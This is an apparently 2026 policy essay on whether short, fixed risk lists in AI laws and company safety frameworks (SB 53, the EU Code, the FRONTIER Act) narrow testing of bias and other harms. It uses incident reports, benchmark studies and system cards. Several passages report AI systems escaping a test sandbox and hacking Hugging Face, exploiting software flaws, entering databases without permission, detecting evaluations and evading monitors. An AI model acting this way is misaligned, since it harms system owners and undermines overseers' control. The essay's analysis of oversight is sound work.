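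Companies can also meet a duty about a named risk on paper. In the podcast, Wiener said that SB 53 requires transparency, not safety testing, and that a developer with no safety policy would have to admit it publicly. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) objects that companies only have to describe what they do, not prove that it works. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that companies must keep their own commitments, but the law provides no systematic way to check that they do. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

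Another weakness is that SB 53 doesn't require developers to report every incident involving a risk on its list. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. The list includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, yet a state official told a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report, according to the news site Mission Local. Developers need only report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

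Enforcement therefore depends on what a company must do about a named risk and on who checks. The EU Code is stronger on both counts, since signatories must evaluate their models for the four specified risks and report to the AI Office. But a critic can reply that if naming a risk makes it enforceable, naming discrimination would make testing for discrimination enforceable too, so defenders of a short list need a reason for leaving other risks off.

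### Scarce experts and irreversible harm

Supporters of short, fixed lists mainly argue that few people can test for these risks or check the results. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter described the market for technical experts willing to work in government as "extremely tight". They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They also wanted the duties to apply only to the 5 to 15 providers they had in mind, with regular reviews.

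A longer list could give the AI Office many more evaluations to review. Suppose each provider releases one model a year and submits one evaluation for each compulsory risk. With four risks, the office would receive roughly 20 to 60 evaluations a year. If the Code also made the dozen or so harms in its appendix of examples compulsory, the office would receive roughly 80 to 240. An understaffed office might then skim all of them, including the ones on biological weapons.

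If effort is scarce, it makes sense to put it first where a mistake would be hardest to undo. Suppose a company can run only one of two tests. One has a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing an attack that would injure a million people, so it prevents 1,000 injuries on average. The other checks for a fault that would injure 100 users a month and has a 50% chance of being in the model. If the company would otherwise notice and fix the fault a month after release, this test prevents only 50 injuries on average. The company should therefore test for the attack.

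If the fault would go unnoticed for two years, the second test would instead be the better choice, preventing 1,200 injuries on average. The argument from severity therefore depends on companies discovering ordinary harms soon after release. It is also stronger for the first few tests for biological weapons than for the hundredth, because once a company has studied a danger thoroughly, another month of work may find more problems in a neglected area, even if the harm there is less severe.

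Experts are also less interchangeable than the argument suggests. Leaving emotional dependence off a list frees little of a virologist's time, because few companies would have assigned a virologist to study it. Money, computing time and general engineers can move between subjects more freely, so a short list mainly saves those.

### Comparing developers

When developers all report on the same subjects, outsiders can ask why one ran fewer tests than its rivals. The Frontier Model Forum thinks agreement on the subjects is growing. Its *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, written after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, called for frameworks to cover CBRN weapons and cyberattacks but found no "broad consensus" on adding others, such as increasingly autonomous systems. By June 2025, the Forum saw a consensus emerging on advanced autonomous behaviour too, and every member's framework covered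 at least two of the three subjects.

This growth is evidence against the fear that early lists would stay fixed. But the consensus the Forum documents is mainly among its own members, the companies the rules would bind. A danger they did not want to examine could stay off such a list for a long time. The Forum also argues that governments generally acknowledge the listed dangers, while culture may shape how people see other AI harms. That argument is reasonable for offensive speech but less convincing for fraud or child sexual abuse material, which most countries outlaw.

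American states are converging as well. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes an "emerging consensus" among state bills on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment, signed in March 2026, brought the act "neatly into alignment with California", according to *The new frontier*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A developer can now prepare much the same documents for both states.

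However, shared categories do not guarantee comparable results. According to the Forum's survey, Anthropic first measured a model's danger against the tools available in 2023, while Meta asked whether the model made possible something that existing tools, including other advanced models, did not. A model that helps with a cyberattack exactly as much as a rival released last year may look dangerous compared with the 2023 tools, even though it adds nothing to what the rival already made possible. Two companies could therefore report opposite conclusions about equally capable models, both under the heading of cyber risk.

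Agreement on test methods would fix this, and it would be easier to reach for three subjects than for fifteen. Researchers could still agree on a standard test for a harm that no law lists. A list mainly gives rival companies a reason to adopt the same test.

### Harms that have their own laws

Legislators have given more attention to other AI harms than to catastrophic ones. When California passed SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that only a few of the states' many AI bills addressed catastrophic risks. SB 53 was the first of those few to become law. Utah required chatbots in various uses to identify themselves as artificial, and older laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection already applied to AI companies. Wiener acknowledged in the podcast that people also worry about biased algorithms, lost jobs and chatbots that encourage suicide. A defender of short lists can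 argue that each of these problems needs its own law, written by people who understand it.

Most such laws do not require anyone to test a general-purpose model before its release. Laws against discrimination in hiring usually let applicants seek redress after they have been rejected. Consumer protection agencies mostly act against products already on sale. A company can obey Utah's rule on chatbots without measuring anything.

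Some European laws come closer. Organisations must assess the impact on people's rights before they process personal data in ways likely to pose a high risk. The AI Act also sets testing rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. But these duties often fall on companies that build on someone else's model and may be unable to fix its biases. Those companies would at least need information from the model's developer. The joint letter on the Code's third draft, also published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), warned that developers could refuse to share this information for optional risks they had not selected.

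Defenders of short lists can reasonably reply that a company may test for bias to avoid being sued, even if no law requires it to. This reply is weaker for harms that victims cannot easily detect or trace. For example, a job applicant may never learn that a model ranked them low, or why.

The AI Act's text also counts against leaving such harms entirely to other laws. As CDT points out, Recital 110 gives harmful bias and damage to privacy as examples of the risks that general-purpose models can pose. Legislators included these examples even though data protection and equality laws already existed.

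### Skills that carry over

Work on listed risks could also make other tests easier, which is the case where k is below zero in the multitask model. The Forum's members want to develop standard methods for assessing capabilities and tools that the whole industry can use. The EU chapter likewise encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. Both concern sharing between companies, but a single company could also use the same tools for tests on different subjects.

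Some testing skills apply to almost any subject, such as running thousands of long conversations with a model, keeping reliable records and repeating the experiment. Bommasani and colleagues report that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so tests may understate the harm the models would do in real use. A technique that solved this problem in tests for loss of control would also help researchers study how a chatbot treats a distressed user.

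The listed risks also overlap with unlisted ones. The EU Code's entry on manipulation mentions exploiting people based on protected characteristics, such as race or disability, so an evaluator who tests for manipulation may learn something about discrimination.

Other skills carry over poorly. Software can check automatically whether a model broke in during a hacking exercise, but a study of emotional dependence has to measure people's feelings and behaviour. The Forum offers no evidence on how often work on one subject has improved tests of another.

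### Gathering evidence before widening the rules

Another argument, from California, concerns timing. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote the resulting report around the motto "trust but verify". They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early on thin evidence may write useless or unnecessary rules, but those that wait may be too late to prevent serious harm.

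They propose starting with rules that produce evidence. Companies would publish information about their models and safety practices, outside researchers would check their claims, whistleblowers could speak safely, and a public body would collect reports of harm after release. Legislators could then use what they learn to write better rules. Wiener put several of the recommendations into SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a later report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law on the same grounds but says it should not be "the final chapter". The American Enterprise Institute also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

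The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law as narrow mainly because it puts its heaviest duties on a few large developers and asks for disclosure instead of imposing technical requirements. That is not an argument for a short list of risks, since a law could ask the same few companies to disclose their tests for bias. Reason also warns that the quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk could become a "mere administrative formality" unless officials analyse and share them.

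California's approach is limited because SB 53 mostly produces evidence about the risks it already names. Company assessments of catastrophic risk may show that the rules on cyberattacks need tightening, but they will provide little evidence about mental health. A legislator who waited for such evidence before adding mental health to the law could wait indefinitely.

Defenders of short lists can answer that some unlisted harms need less new evidence. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on an international scientific review, report clear evidence of harm from scams, bias, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent. They describe the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as growing but unclear, so a law meant to reduce uncertainty would reasonably start with those three risks. This argument does not cover emotional dependence, which appears in neither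 group. Evidence that models in general are biased also does not establish how biased the next one will be.

Events have since strengthened the case for listing cyberattacks early. *Trust but Verify* reports that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. If lawmakers had waited for such incidents before naming the risk, developers would have had less reason to prepare for them.

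Both Californian reports also warn that early choices can last for years, so starting with a narrow list is safe only if legislators later revisit it. A federal law could make that harder. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and override the states. If Congress adopted the proposal with a fixed list, a state that discovered a new danger might be unable to add it to the list.

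### Where defenders and critics disagree about the facts

Part of this dispute is about values, such as how to weigh a small chance of mass death against common but lesser harms. Evidence could settle four other points.

If developers had already chosen the listed risks, a law that copied their choices may have changed little, and the lack of other tests would look more like neglect. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 codified developers' voluntary commitments, and Anthropic said it would formalise what companies already did, according to Semafor's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. By contrast, CSET judged that the EU chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53, so companies may have influenced the law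 as well as followed it.

If the Forum is right that developers manage a broad range of risks alongside the extreme ones, their published test results should already include serious work on bias, privacy and mental health. Critics expect to find little or none. That would undermine the Forum's reassurance, whatever the reason for the gap.

Changes to the lists give more direct evidence of whether lists affect what companies test. Critics predict that a company will test a risk less after dropping it from its list, and that adding a risk will take effort away from others. Defenders who think each risk has its own budget, or that testing skills carry over between risks, expect work on the other risks to hold steady or grow.

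Finally, defenders assume that companies, courts or regulators will notice unlisted harms soon enough to limit the damage. Critics think many people may suffer before anyone notices. In the example of the two tests, searching for the ordinary fault is the better choice if that fault would otherwise go unnoticed for more than 20 months.

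## Did developers follow the lists or write them?

A third view is that governments took their lists from the companies, as Senator Wiener's office and Anthropic suggested about SB 53. If a list copied tests that companies already ran, it could not have led them to choose those tests.

Dates can test part of this view, because a rule cannot have caused tests that developers ran before anyone proposed it.

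### How the lists narrowed

Testing models for bias became standard before testing them for weapons risks did. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI measured how the model associated words with gender, race and religion, but did not test whether it could help with weapons or hacking. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, covered twelve areas, including weapons, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own, as well as bias, privacy, influence operations, economic effects and users' overreliance on the model. More than 50 outside experts probed GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether an early version could copy itself and acquire resources, and judged it ineffective at this. No government required any of these tests.

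A much narrower list followed in May 2023 in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues. It names nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, weapons acquisition, persuasion, deception and self-proliferation. Bias is absent because the paper considers only extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Shevlane's co-authors included OpenAI and Anthropic staff, academics and people from nonprofits.

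Bias reappeared among the listed risks in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test for five groups of risks: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; a model's use of tools and control of physical systems; self-replication; and societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

Three months later, Executive Order 14110 kept most of this list. The four subjects on which developers had to report their tests closely match the first four groups in the July commitments, but none matches the fifth. The order still dealt with discrimination at length in a separate part, mainly through instructions to federal agencies, but it did not require developers to report their tests for it.

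The companies' own policies were narrowing in the same months. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, concentrated on catastrophic misuse, such as help with CBRN weapons, and models that act autonomously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December and tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. In its introduction, OpenAI credits the July commitments and other companies' scaling policies but does not mention the executive order issued seven weeks earlier. It places bias under its other safety work.

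OpenAI also gave practical reasons for its choice of categories. It wanted a "relatively compact set", and separate categories would let specialists in each field build the tests, though this could lock testing into those categories. But OpenAI called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive", so it included an extra category for unknown risks.

Google DeepMind's early list was narrower than its testing. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The company reported that it was already testing for chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers, and described them as candidates for inclusion. They were on its list by late 2025. This is good evidence that a developer can test for a danger before listing it, although these dangers are closely related to the biological ones already on the list. It is weaker evidence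 about whether DeepMind would test for something as different as emotional dependence.

A few days after DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish policies on severe risks, but each company could decide which risks those were. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), eleven of the twelve policies in existence by December 2025 covered biological or chemical weapons, and eleven covered hacking or malware. Six covered automated AI research, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's list of four risks names separately. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation, and only Cohere and NVIDIA listed discrimination. METR notes that Cohere's and NVIDIA's policies emphasise risks in particular areas of use instead of catastrophic risk alone.

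The companies could have chosen very different lists, so their agreement supports the view that the priorities came from within the industry. The agreement is weaker evidence than twelve independent choices would be, because the later companies could read the earlier policies and some expected to come under the EU's rules.

Officials reused one another's wording. The July commitments refer to a model's "capacity to control physical systems". The same phrase appears in the G7 countries' code of conduct for AI developers, from October 2023, and in Recital 110 of the EU AI Act. The EU Code's drafters acknowledged in Appendix 1.4 that they took "international approaches" into account when they specified their four risks. Recital 110 included bias, but the four risks did not. As with the executive order, bias appeared in a general statement about AI risks but not in the specific duty on developers.

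California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), signed two months after the final Code appeared, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The practices companies agree on can therefore affect how they comply with the law, even after legislators have fixed its list of risks.

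| Document | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack | Autonomy or loss of control | Manipulation | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 system card (March 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shevlane and colleagues (May 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| White House commitments, testing (July 2023) | All but nuclear | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's first policy (September 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
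| Executive Order 14110, reporting duty (October 2023) | Biological only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI (December 2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind (May 2024) | Biological only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU Code, fixed risks (July 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 53 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The last column is easy to misread. Most of these documents concern catastrophic risk, so their authors left bias out on purpose, and a company could still test for it under another policy. The table shows which dangers people singled out for special treatment, not how much testing of any kind took place.

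The manipulation column doesn't fit well with the view that the drafters copied developers' lists. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, three months before the final EU Code made it compulsory to assess the risk of manipulation, so on this point the drafters went against a leading developer.

### What happened when the executive order ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which looks like a natural test. If the order had been why developers tested for the dangers it named, they should have tested for them less afterwards.

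Developers kept testing for the listed dangers after the revocation. METR describes biological tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. They included trials of how much the model helped novices and a test of whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. OpenAI reported the same month that its research agent was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Both companies must have begun these tests before the revocation or very soon after it, so the longer record is more informative. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frontier safety frameworks in February 2025, and all three covered weapons and cyberattacks. Eleven months after the revocation, the same dangers still dominated the twelve policies that METR compared.

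The companies may have tested for their own reasons, perhaps because their staff feared these dangers or their managers feared the lawsuits and bad publicity that would follow an attack. But lock-in would produce the same outcome, since by 2025 the larger developers already had specialists and working test suites.

A developer with no inherited tests would help us tell lock-in from independent concern about the dangers, because it would have little to lock it in. xAI, founded in 2023, comes closest. Its policy covers CBRN and cyber weapons and loss of control, as we would expect if it were independently concerned about them. However, xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, and it could borrow test suites and hire people from its rivals. Spending would be better evidence. A company that only reran old tests after January 2025 would fit the lock-in explanation, while one that paid for new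 and expensive studies probably still thought the danger was real. But its specialists might have proposed those studies out of habit.

It was also a mild test, because the order had been in force for less than 15 months and required only disclosure. The Commerce Department never finalised its proposed rule for regular reports. Other pressures remained after the order ended. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their policies by a summit in Paris in February 2025, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to begin that August. Even the American government kept much of the list. When the Commerce Department reorganised its AI testing institute in June 2025, it told the new body to focus on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

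What happened to the harms the order left out matters more for displacement. If the order had drawn staff away from studying bias, some of that work might have returned after January 2025, unless lock-in prevented it. But in July 2025 Trump signed another order, against "woke AI" in federal purchasing, which gave companies that sell to the government a reason to cut work on bias or keep quiet about it. If a researcher found that this work had not recovered, they could not tell whether the cause was habits formed under the earlier order or the new political pressure.

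### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress had passed no comparable law by the end of 2026, but it had several proposals before it. The leading House bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. It takes its list almost directly from California's SB 53, repeating that law's harm thresholds, its requirement of a single incident, its three kinds of conduct and its main exclusions. The main change is to the entry on weapons, where the bill adds cyber weapons and replaces California's test of expert-level help with a test of whether the help is publicly available.

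The bill would also require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years, to hire licensed outside organisations to assess how well they control catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it. To get a licence, an organisation would submit its proposed benchmarks and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to find every part of the plan adequate for that purpose. This would give evaluators a strong reason to invest in tests for the listed dangers but no reason to invest in tests for others. The Under Secretary would review the rules for company frameworks every year and could raise the thresholds that decide which companies are covered, but the bill's rulemaking section gives the official no power to add a danger to the definition.

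Anthropic's proposals draw on both California law and industry practice. In June, its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposed duties covering four "Enumerated Risk categories": biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The company recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with that in California's SB 53, and automated research was already common in developers' policies. The four categories omit chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's own policy covered. The company expected that the set "may need to be adjusted over time".

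Under this proposal, a developer would have to publish a system card only if a new model was materially more capable than its earlier models in one of the four categories, or had materially weaker safeguards there. A company might release a model that was no better at hacking or biology but much better at forming emotional bonds with users, which the categories don't cover. It would have no duty under this provision to publish a system card, though it could still choose to.

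In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 sets, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised the draft as "remarkably rigid". The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and because the bill would override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules. The bill would leave state laws on child safety in place. But Hashim credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on automated research and on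 models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws.

An OpenAI proposal from June covers dangers that developers had listed for years, but it goes well beyond their existing tests. It relies on measures of loss of control and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that these measures "do not yet exist". A law on these lines would require measurements that nobody yet knew how to make.

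Some politicians wanted to take rule-writing away from companies altogether. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a congressional proposal from November 2026, says that a few powerful developers write their own safeguards "with virtually no oversight". It would have federal agencies set hazard levels, modelled on those for nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, and place government examiners inside the companies. Yet the hazard levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, much the same dangers that the companies had chosen. The examiners would look only at national security. The politicians behind the proposal may have judged for themselves that these dangers were the gravest, or the earlier lists may have shaped their idea of what an AI danger is.

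Recent events also gave lawmakers their own reasons for listing risks. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought to add containment wording to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The founders of a new House caucus on AI safety cited the same incident in November (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). These events involved dangers already on most lists, so they strengthened existing entries more than they added new ones.

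Some proposals were broader. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles from Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, for addressing catastrophic risks "and other AI harms". Campaigners were more willing to put the extreme dangers first. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) sent the Senate a letter signed by groups including Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports, which are best known for protecting families and consumers. The signatories asked for binding standards on catastrophic risks as a minimum, and mentioned safety rules for children's use of chatbots among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

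### What the order of events can prove

Developers and their partners had tested for help with weapons, hacking and self-replication by March 2023, before any of the rules that now name these dangers, so the tests did not begin because of those rules.

The lists may still have increased testing. If a company ran two hacking exercises before a law and twenty afterwards, the early ones show that the idea came before the law, but not why the company added eighteen more. Companies can also respond to a rule before it exists. European legislators were already negotiating duties for general-purpose models when OpenAI released GPT-4. A company that expects a duty next year may build the tests this year, so a test can come before the rule that caused it.

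Some evidence also suggests that the lists influenced developers. Meta's first policy covered only chemical and biological risks and cybersecurity, according to METR's comparison. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) noted that by November 2025 this danger appeared in SB 53, the EU Code, a Senate bill and some companies' policies. Meta had refused to sign the Code, but SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model evades control, so the law is a plausible reason for the change. Meta might also have followed its rivals or become more worried as its models grew more capable. The dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

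Developers and regulators may also have similar lists because they listened to the same people. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the May 2023 paper on extreme risks, later helped lead the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter. Two of their co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jade Leung, took senior posts at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. If a small group of researchers advised both sides, the list came from those researchers rather than from either side. Agreement between companies and governments would then be weaker evidence for the list than it looks, since both could have missed the same harms.

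If lawmakers copied their lists from developers, a law could have caused a smaller share of any displacement. In the multitask model with k at 0.5, suppose a company's own concerns have already raised its gain from listed work from 1 to 1.4, reducing its unlisted work from 0.67 to 0.40 without any law. If a new law that repeats the company's list then raises the gain to 1.5, unlisted work falls to 0.33. The law accounts for a fall of 0.07, and the company's own priorities account for 0.27.

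A company's safety policy is also a risk list. If OpenAI's decision to track four categories in December 2023 led its managers to move people away from work on bias or overreliance, the list displaced that work even though no legislator wrote it. Even if governments copied developers' lists and so didn't start the narrowing of testing, the companies' own lists may have narrowed it earlier.

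## What developers test and what they leave untested

Most of the reports that companies publish contain little about harms such as bias and environmental damage, as we would expect if the companies' own lists had narrowed their testing. But some of these gaps predate the lists, and developers give other reasons for them.

### Reports on social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the first large count of how developers report on seven social impacts: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who prepare data and moderate content. None is among the four risks that the EU Code makes every signatory assess. The paper covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later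 sources, such as academic papers and online leaderboards. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources, and the other 37 contained at least some results from a model's own developer.

Annotators scored each source from 0 to 3 on each impact. They gave 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague statement, such as that the company checks for bias, 2 for a score on a named test, and 3 for a result with enough detail for readers to understand how the developer obtained it. For environmental and financial costs, they looked for figures on hardware and resource use instead of test scores.

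First-party reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. The difference held for all seven impacts in a statistical model that accounted for variation between providers and countries. Third-party sources had roughly 9 to 100 times the odds of reaching a higher score than first-party sources, depending on the impact.

These figures probably overstate how much more outsiders test than developers do. The researchers found outside papers by searching for evaluations of each impact, so they would have missed outside studies of the same model that didn't cover that impact, but they included developers' reports regardless of what they covered. Suppose ten university groups study a model and only one looks at bias, in enough detail to score 3. A search for papers on bias would find only that one and give an average of 3, although the average across all ten groups is 0.3.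 The high outside scores still show that people without a developer's resources can test for bias in detail.

Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows how much electricity a training run used, or how many people labelled its data and under what working conditions. Just 15 of the 186 release reports covered those conditions.

Reporting on bias and the environment has also declined. The table gives yearly averages of the quarterly scores from Reuel and colleagues, weighted so that every model counts equally.

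| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

Most of the fall in environmental reporting came too early for risk lists to have caused it. The average fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.75 for those released in the first quarter of 2023, before Shevlane and colleagues published their list of extreme risks in May 2023. Each quarter includes only four models, so the exact figures mean little, but the average stayed below 1 afterwards.

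The results for bias fit displacement better, because average reporting on bias fell in 2024, after the lists appeared. But average reporting on sensitive content, which the fixed lists also leave out, barely changed that year. If developers had moved staff from social impacts in general to weapons and hacking, both averages should have fallen. The average for bias then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest since early 2023. The EU published its Code in that quarter, though the study includes only 11 models from those three months.

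Averages like these also shift when the mix of developers releasing models changes. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing each developer with its own past, and they still found declines. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 but only vaguely for its most recent release. Reporting by Google and Anthropic followed a similar pattern.

In a rough comparison of sixteen developers, the five that had published frontier safety frameworks, which list severe risks, by the end of 2025 (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 1.60 for their reporting on bias. The other eleven averaged 0.49. The five are mostly richer, and many of their reports are older than their lists, so the lists could still have reduced reporting from a higher starting point. Cohere, the only one of the five whose framework lists discrimination, scored 1.83, while Google scored 2.0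 without listing it.

### Why falling scores do not establish displacement

Reuel and colleagues looked at evaluations that developers had carried out with the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them because they dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. This was sensible for a study of social impacts, but it means the data leave out one side of the trade-off, the testing of listed dangers.

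If a company's bias score falls from 2 to 1, the score alone doesn't show why. Displacement would be a good explanation if the company's biosecurity tests grew from three to twelve in the same year and the same team ran both kinds of test. If its biosecurity tests also fell, the company was probably cutting back on testing or publishing overall.

The study also measures reporting rather than testing, and its annotators did not judge the quality of the tests. A company would lose points if it replaced a poor but well-described bias test with a better one that it described briefly.

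### Gaps in the public benchmarks

Public benchmarks have a very different gap. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the capabilities and propensities that the EU Code names as possible sources of systemic risk. The researchers used public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to identify the benchmarks these companies used. They dropped tests of coding and mathematics and kept five benchmarks whose questions might be relevant to the Code. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts, which brought the total to 194,955 questions across six benchmarks. An AI model sorted the questions into the Code's categories, and human experts labelled a sample of 597 to check the model's sorting.

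On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. That leaves about 7% for everything else. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI on its own.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of this result. MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, supplies 115,700 of the questions. BBQ, a test for social bias, supplies another 58,492. Academics wrote both before 2023, when the lists began to appear. The two benchmarks cover what researchers could easily turn into questions at the time, including social bias. As a result, the collection has tens of thousands of questions on social bias, which the lists leave out, and none on abilities central to loss of control.

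The result is weak evidence about what developers test privately. A multiple-choice question can test a model's knowledge of how to avoid surveillance, but to learn whether it would evade a monitor, evaluators have to give it tools and a task and watch what it does. Developers now run such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of about 12 pages on whether the model can evade monitoring.

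The six benchmarks also exclude specialist tests of biological risk. Prandi and colleagues found tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents but left them out of their collection. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what such a test can add. OpenAI gave the group access to the model on 26 October, three weeks before release. SecureBio found that an early version, running without OpenAI's separate biological filters, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused from the start, so the finding led OpenAI to strengthen one of several layers of protection.

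Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show that a developer complies with the Code, and their data support this. But a developer that relied only on these six benchmarks would test for bias and neglect loss of control, which is the reverse of what critics of risk lists fear.

### The search for unknown risks

Frontier safety frameworks have a more consistent gap. In the 2025 review that gave one company 0% for open-ended searches, reviewers examined twelve companies' frameworks and found that nearly all lacked a systematic way to identify unknown risks.

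A company's procedure for identifying risks can still lead it back to familiar ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* makes risk identification the first step in managing risk. In its report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it looked for severe harms from manipulation by focusing on the domains that its own experts judged "least remote". This is a reasonable use of a limited budget, but it is less likely to uncover a harm that the experts haven't thought of.

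The review does not establish that lists caused this gap, because all twelve companies have lists, leaving no comparison group. Developers' practice before 2023, when they had no lists, would offer a comparison. OpenAI's wide-ranging tests of GPT-4, for example, came before its framework. If companies ran more of these broad exercises before they had lists than afterwards, that would be some evidence that lists displace testing. If they ran such exercises but never recorded how, the review may have found a gap in documentation rather than in testing.

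Developers sometimes test for behaviour that few rules mention. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on whether the model communicates with other AI agents when nobody intended it to. A researcher would need to know how OpenAI came to worry about this behaviour before concluding that the concern came from an open-ended search for risks.

### What the latest system cards cover

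The cards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in autumn 2026 are a better guide to current practice than a study that ended in 2025. The table below classifies the harms they cover. "Result" means a card's summary, one of its headings or a press account of it gives an outcome. "Section" means the card has a section of tests or assessments for that harm. A dash means it is unclear whether the harm was tested. The table does not mark any harm as absent, because a test may be in a section with a broad title or in a separate document. A harm counts as listed if it is one of the EU Code's four specified risks.

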